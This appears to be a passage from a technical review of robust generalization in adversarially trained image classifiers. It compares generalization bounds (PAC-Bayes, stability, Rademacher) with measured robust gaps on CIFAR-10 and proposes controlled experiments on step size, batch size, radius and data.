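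The theory has no finite training set, so it can't describe a generalization gap or overfitting. It covers the end of continuous-time training on the expected loss, where step size, batch size and training time no longer matter.

### Gradient noise and repeated examples

None of these models combines repeated passes over the same training data with noisy gradients from small batches, but both are present when robust overfitting occurs on CIFAR-10.

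| Model | Reuses training examples | Has gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | no | yes |
| Very wide network | yes | no |
| Small vision transformer | yes | no |
| Linear attention | no | no |

The simplifications in these models matter most for the dispute about step size. Sun and colleagues argue that gradient noise narrows the gap between robust training and test loss. In linear regression, noise can raise the robust test loss, but this result covers only training in which every example is new. The wide-network and vision-transformer models allow repeated training on the same examples, but they leave out gradient noise, so they can't show whether it reduces overfitting.

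Real networks also learn their own features. An infinitely wide network keeps its initial kernel, and linear regression has no features to learn. The vision transformer learns which patches to use, but its data contain only one useful feature per class. These models therefore can't show a network first learning robust features and later memorizing details of individual images, which is a common account of what happens on CIFAR-10.

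It may be feasible to analyze a model with both noise and repetition. Sabelli notes that exact equations of this kind already exist for ordinary training with several passes through the data and small batches. Extending them to adversarial training could make it possible to track robust training loss and robust test loss together. This would show, for a simple model, whether a larger α/b narrows the gap between them by more than it raises the training loss.

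## How well the bounds predict measured gaps

A bound can be useful because it is small enough to guarantee something, or because it is larger for networks with larger gaps. The second property matters much more for advice about training factors. Suppose two networks have robust generalization gaps of 0.1 and 0.2. Bounds of 500 and 900 guarantee nothing, but they put the networks in the right order. A bound of 0.3 for both guarantees that neither gap exceeds 0.3, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the networks.

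### Why most values are vacuous

Most of the bounds use constants that hold for every possible set of weights, and they multiply these constants over layers or add them up over training steps. The stability bound for the cross-entropy loss in PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, is typical. If the network's output and the gradient of that output both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the weights, the bound grows by about 1.3 with every update, even at a perturbation radius of zero. Over the 78,000 updates of the usual CIFAR-10 schedule, it exceeds 100,000.

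Capacity bounds grow with the size of the network. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) evaluates one term of a standard Rademacher bound for a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers and 12,288 units per layer, and a billion training examples, and gets about 365. Chu's own bound doesn't explicitly contain width or depth, but like the Wasserstein bound of Kim and Kwon, it hardly shrinks with more data when the inputs have many dimensions.

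PAC-Bayes bounds avoid both problems, but they are small only if training ends close to the center of the prior. A randomly initialized network is too far from a trained one to serve as that center, so the successful approach has been to choose a better prior.

### Bounds below 1 for random networks

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds on the robust test error of neural networks. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, extended the work and compared the bounds with results on test images. The method has four steps:

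1. Train a network on part of the training set and center the prior on its weights.
2. Use the remaining images to train the posterior, which has a mean and a variance for every weight. This stage uses PGD attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 1 and penalizes the KL divergence from the prior.
3. Draw 300 sets of weights from the posterior. For each set, classify 10,000 noisy copies of every remaining image, and count the image as correct only if the right class wins by a large enough majority.
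4. Put the resulting error rate into a PAC-Bayes bound.

The third step is called randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the network assigns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64, and a radius of 1 requires a share of 97.7%. A count of votes thus replaces the search for the worst perturbation.

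For the fourth step, let q be the error rate from the third step and n the number of remaining images. The bound is the largest p for which

kl(q, p) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where kl(q, p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The table shows the bound for q = 0.3, n = 15,000 and δ = 0.01.

| KL(Q‖P) | Bound on robust test error |
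|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 |

This form of the bound never exceeds 1, but a value close to 1 is as useless as one above 1. The divergence is small only if the posterior stays very near the prior. If every weight has a noise variance of 0.01 and the divergence is 300, the posterior's center can move only about 2.4 in total.

Mustafa and colleagues used a network with 4.8 million weights for MNIST and one with 41 million for CIFAR-10. They used half of the MNIST training images and 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images for the prior, which left 15,000 CIFAR-10 images for the posterior and the bound. They plotted the results without listing values. The bounds were below 1 on both datasets and barely exceeded the certified test error, the share of test images that the smoothed networks get wrong or can't certify.

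The bound includes an allowance for drawing only 300 networks. In the main text of both papers, this allowance is ln(2/δ) divided by the number of images, but a restatement in each appendix divides by the number of networks. The appendix version is right, because the same 300 networks classify all the images. For q = 0.3 and a divergence of 300, the bound is 0.49 with the correct version and 0.41 with the other, so it is non-vacuous either way.

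#### What makes the value small

The bound is small largely because most of the learning happens in the first stage, which produces the prior. If the second stage left the weights unchanged, the divergence would be zero and the bound would just be a confidence limit from testing the first network on 15,000 images not used to train it. Any network, however it was trained, would get a non-vacuous bound this way. The divergence measures only how far the second stage moves the weights, so the bound can't explain why the first stage generalizes.

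The experiments fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, a posterior trained from a random prior did no better than guessing. When the first stage ran without dropout (switching off random units during training), the prior often reached a training error near zero, but the posterior got stuck at a training error of about 50%. The posterior is trained on images that were not used to train the prior, so an overfitted prior starts with a high error on them.

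Removing the KL penalty lowered the training error and made the bound vacuous. Mustafa and colleagues describe this as the generalization gap exploding, but the plots for this experiment compare the bound with the training error and omit the test error. They show that the bound depends on the penalty, though the true gap may have changed much less.

They also note that the gap was about the same for the networks with 4.8 million and 41 million weights, and conclude that the KL divergence measures complexity better than the number of weights does. The two networks had different training datasets and different priors, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

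#### Why the result doesn't cover ordinary networks

The guarantee applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior, not to the single network at the posterior's center, which is what people normally use. Randomness in the weights also keeps the bound small. Bounds for a fixed network contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is 65,536 for 16 layers with a norm of 2 each. For random weights, 1/σ_w replaces that product, where σ_w is the standard deviation of the weight noise, and σ_w = 0.01 gives a value of 100.

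But random weights make a network easier to attack. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights and a weight vector of length 1, adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each weight raises the vector's average length to about 1.14. An ℓ2 attack can then lower the margin by 14% more. Smoothing the input compensates, because the noise on the image limits the classifier's sensitivity whatever the weights are. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fixed networks trained without smoothing had a higher error under PGD than the smoothed networks' certified training error.

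The method is also limited to ℓ2 attacks of moderate size, and the plots cover radii only up to 1.4. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the radius of 1.6 that a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies at σ = 0.5. Less input noise gives better bounds for weak attacks, but at σ = 0.25 the bounds collapsed from a radius of 0.7 upward, close to the unanimous-vote limit of 0.8. Training and certifying one CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

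### Ranking 1,344 trained networks

The largest test of ranking comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, who trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They varied eight settings:

- architecture (ResNet-18 and wide residual networks with 28 and 34 layers)
- training method (ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that puts more weight on misclassified images)
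- number of attack steps (1 or 10)
- optimizer (plain gradient descent or AWP)
- batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation, extra data and early stopping (each on or off)

A full grid would have 1,536 networks, but the actual number is smaller because ordinary training has no attack steps to vary. The gap, measured as the difference in error rate under a ten-step PGD attack, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the step size or the perturbation radius, and every run followed the same 200-epoch schedule unless it stopped early. Their results therefore bear on the quantities inside the bounds, such as norms and flatness, but not directly on the dispute about step size.

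For each network they calculated 17 measures on the training images, and eight of these also on attacked training images. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs ranked in the same order by the measure and the gap, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. If three networks have gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points and measure values of 1, 3 and 2, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3.

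The table shows τ for some of the measures. The second column covers only networks with a robust training loss of at most 1.5. For the third column, Kim and colleagues sorted networks into groups whose robust training losses differ by at most 0.1 and averaged τ over the groups. We would expect a positive τ for all the measures from path norm down, based on either bounds or the usual argument for flat minima.

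| Measure | All networks | Loss at most 1.5 | Similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Number of weights | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
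| Sensitivity to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Rise in robust loss under random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Rise in ordinary loss under the worst weight change | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

#### The training loss as a predictor

The robust training loss tracks the gap best. In about 89% of pairs of networks, the network with the lower loss has the larger gap. Kim and colleagues take this as a warning that fitting attacked training images too closely harms robust generalization, and they found the highest robust test accuracy at training losses between 0.5 and 1.0. But a better fit to the training images widens the gap unless the test error falls by as much. Across all the networks, lower robust training loss went with higher robust test accuracy (τ = −0.58).

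Kim and colleagues also fitted linear formulas to the networks with a loss of at most 1.5. The robust training loss together with one other measure explained between 86% and 91% of the variance in the gap. The best of these formulas was

gap in points ≈ 57.3 − 23.9 · (robust training loss) − 514 · (length of the input gradient)

The formula predicts a gap of 35 points for a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.02. No formula explained more than 48% of the variance in robust test accuracy, so predicting the gap is much easier than predicting which network will withstand attacks best.

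The input gradient keeps some predictive value even among networks with similar loss. The direction of the correlation is surprising, since a larger gradient usually makes a network easier to attack. For a small attack, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the gradient, so among networks with equal robust loss, those with larger gradients have lower ordinary loss. This difference may explain the correlation, and the correlation is not a reason to make the gradient larger.

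#### Flatness

The measure of weight noise comes closest to the PAC-Bayes argument. It is 1/σ′, where σ′ is the largest noise level that raises the error by less than 10 points. By this formula a high value means a sharper minimum, although the paper describes it as a sign of flatness. The correlation of 0.59 over all networks is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because a network that already misclassifies every attacked training image can't get any worse and so counts as perfectly flat. Such a network also has no gap, since it fails on the test images too. Most of the 192 networks with ordinary training are probably of this kind. When Kim and colleagues left out networks with a high robust loss, the correlation fell to 0.26, and among networks with similar loss it became slightly negative.

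The second-to-last row is the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, which predicted robust test loss well in their own experiments. Here a sharper surface goes with a smaller gap, but also with lower robust test accuracy (τ = −0.42). The two studies largely agree once we allow for their different targets, since Stutz and colleagues were predicting test performance and the target here is the gap.

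The result in the last row depends on early stopping. Among networks with a loss of at most 1.5 that trained to the end, the sharper ones had clearly smaller gaps, but with early stopping this relationship disappeared. Neither result supports using flatness to predict the gap, though AWP may still improve robustness for reasons these measures don't capture.

#### Holding one setting fixed

The product of Frobenius norms correlates only weakly with the gap across all networks because it depends strongly on the architecture. Its logarithm is about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for the 28-layer wide network. Suppose two ResNets have logarithms of 60 and 90 and gaps of 20 and 40 points, and two wide networks have logarithms of 150 and 190 and gaps of 15 and 35 points. Within each architecture, the larger logarithm goes with the larger gap, but τ for all four networks is zero. This is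 Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears when the groups are combined.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by averaging τ in two ways. For ψ, they compared networks that differ in only one setting and averaged τ over all combinations of the other settings. For π, they fixed one setting, let the other seven vary, and averaged τ over the values of the fixed setting. With the architecture fixed, π for the product of Frobenius norms is 0.37, twice the overall value, while π for the product of spectral norms stays near zero at 0.03.

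The correlation changed more for boundary thickness, which measures how gradually a network's confidence shifts between an image and an attacked version of it. Its inventors had reported that a thicker boundary goes with a smaller gap. Across all 1,344 networks, its correlation with the gap (τ) was −0.02, but the correlation was strong among those trained with PGD, the only training method the inventors had tested.

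Kim and colleagues prefer π because ψ has very large standard deviations. Part of that spread arises because the number of attack steps has only two values, so each τ for that setting compares a single pair and must be 1 or −1. If 85% of pairs agree, ψ and its standard deviation are both about 0.7. But ψ is the better guide to cause and effect, because seven settings still vary in π and any of them can produce a correlation.

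By that standard, the product of Frobenius norms does fairly well, with ψ between 0.35 and 0.62 for every setting except architecture. The product of spectral norms again does badly, with no value above 0.17. Kim and colleagues examined norms and margins separately, whereas the deep-network bound divides the norms by the margin γ, so these results don't test the bound directly. A network with large weights and equally large margins would look worse by its norms alone than it does in the bound.

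The study's second test used more than 100 public models from RobustBench. The robust training loss and the input gradient still correlated with the gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The correlation held up less well for the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along every path through the network and adds up the products. Its τ was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, but rose to 0.24 and 0.55 among models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues also measured the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the CIFAR-10 models, and in all but two it rose almost linearly with the PGD gap.

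### Related studies of ordinary training

Studies of ordinary training have also found that averages can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether each of 24 measures orders generalization gaps correctly in every training environment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. None did, although some were right in most environments. Average correlations had hidden many of the failures, including those of measures that stopped predicting the order when the size of the training set changed.

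*Position* (2025) argues that a good measure should be as stable as generalization itself, which changes little when the optimizer, network size or stopping rule is modestly changed. Many measures fail this test. One simple bound passes because it depends on the functions a network can represent and not on its trained weights, but this also means it can't show how the training procedure affects generalization. The standard needs some adjustment for adversarial training, where the stopping rule alone can change the gap a lot.

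Flatness has predicted the gap better in ordinary training. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of data augmentation, and within each kind the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap was above 0.58. Randomly changing up to 40% of the labels made the minima sharper and the correlation stronger. Since wrong labels can raise both sharpness and the gap, this doesn't show that one causes the other.

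Xu and Zhang cite the negative correlations for margin and smoothness as a reason to look for other measures, such as their Weight-Curvature Index. A comparison like that of Kim and colleagues would test the index, and Xu and Zhang's later measurements along the sharpest directions, more rigorously than following single training runs.

### How early stopping can create a correlation

The loss surface gets sharper during robust overfitting, so early stopping finds flatter minima, as Stutz and colleagues point out. Early stopping also leaves a smaller gap, so sharpness and the gap can be correlated even if neither influences the other.

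Suppose four networks stop training early and four train to the end. The stopped networks have curvatures around 10 and gaps around 10 points, and the fully trained ones have curvatures around 40 and gaps around 30 points. Within each group, curvature and gap are unrelated, so half of the 12 within-group pairs agree and half disagree. All 16 pairs that combine a stopped network with a fully trained one agree. Over all 28 pairs, τ is 16/28, or 0.57. A bound that grew with curvature would seem to rank these networks well, but it would only separate the stopped networks from the fully trained ones.

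Comparing only networks with the same stopping rule would expose the problem here, but it can also hide a real effect. If longer training widens the gap by raising the curvature, holding the training time fixed hides much of the curvature's influence. Correlations alone can't show whether curvature widens the gap or only rises with training time. An experimenter would have to change the curvature directly while keeping the training time and the fit to the training images as constant as possible.

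### What a controlled sweep has to hold constant

Changing one training factor usually changes something else as well. The table lists the main problems for the factors in the bounds.

| Factor | What changes with it | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Weight decay per update, progress in training | Keep step size times weight decay fixed, and compare at equal robust training loss |
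| Batch size | Number of updates at a fixed number of epochs | Run one sweep with equal epochs and one with equal updates |
| Perturbation radius | Difficulty of both training and testing | Also test every network at one common radius |
| Amount of data | Number of updates at a fixed number of epochs | Keep the number of updates fixed |
| Input dimension | Length of the images, size of the attack relative to them | State which norms stay fixed |
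| Curvature | Fit to the training images | Compare at equal robust training loss |

Some of these controls conflict. With four times as many images per batch, a run can match either the old number of epochs or the old number of updates, but not both. If a sweep with fixed epochs and a sweep with fixed updates disagree, the batch size probably affects the gap through the length of training. Matching the robust training loss can also require different training times, so a study should report those too.

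Every sweep should also report robust training error and robust test error separately, use the same rule for choosing checkpoints, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs in their step-size sweep but reported only test accuracy.

### Radius, network size, dimension and data

The evidence is most consistent for the perturbation radius. In several experiments already described, a larger radius gave a larger gap or more robust overfitting. Those experiments generally used the same radius for training and testing, so they don't show which of the two matters. PRBench compares worst-case and random perturbations across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that train on random perturbations had smaller gaps than adversarial training but were less robust to attacks. The attack term in the stability bound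 would predict this ordering of the gaps, but the greater difficulty of adversarial training's task could also explain it.

Network size matters less than many bounds suggest. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of weights and the gap (τ = −0.03), but they tested only three networks, two of which differ only in depth. Rice and colleagues' results for wider networks also suggest that size matters less.

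Chu examined depth, width and input dimension using the difference between the Rademacher complexity of attacked losses and that of ordinary losses. In theory, this difference is at most the largest average rise in loss that an attack can cause. For a network of the kind analyzed earlier, if the activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, that rise is at most the radius times the product of the layers' norms. Six layers, each with a norm of 2, and a radius of 0.1 give a bound of 6.4. A seventh such layer would double the bound, so it still depends on depth, and more training data would not lower it.

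In Chu's classification experiments, the difference in complexity did not grow sharply with depth, width or input dimension. This suggests that the large factors for network size in earlier bounds come from the proofs. But Rademacher complexity describes a whole class of functions, and the gap for a trained network may behave differently. The result for dimension also depends on which weight norm stays fixed, as it does for linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues' resolution experiment doesn't settle the question because it also changed the relative strength of the attack.

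Extra data clearly shrinks the gap, but partly by making the training set harder to fit. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, extra unlabeled images reduced the difference between test and training error from 52.1 to 5.7 points. Higher training error accounted for 32.5 points of that reduction, and lower test error for 13.9. Like Stutz and colleagues, Kim and colleagues only compared training with and without extra data. This comparison shows the direction of the effect but not the rate at which the gap shrinks, which is the main difference between the bounds.

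Training on 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 images, with the number of updates, the step sizes and the radius fixed, could distinguish the capacity bound from the stability bound. A capacity bound for a fixed class of networks predicts that the gap halves between the smallest and the largest set. In the stability bound, the sampling term would fall to a quarter, and the attack term would stay the same once training makes many passes over the data. A gap that leveled off well above zero at a large radius but not at a small one would be much better evidence for the attack term than any of the correlations above.
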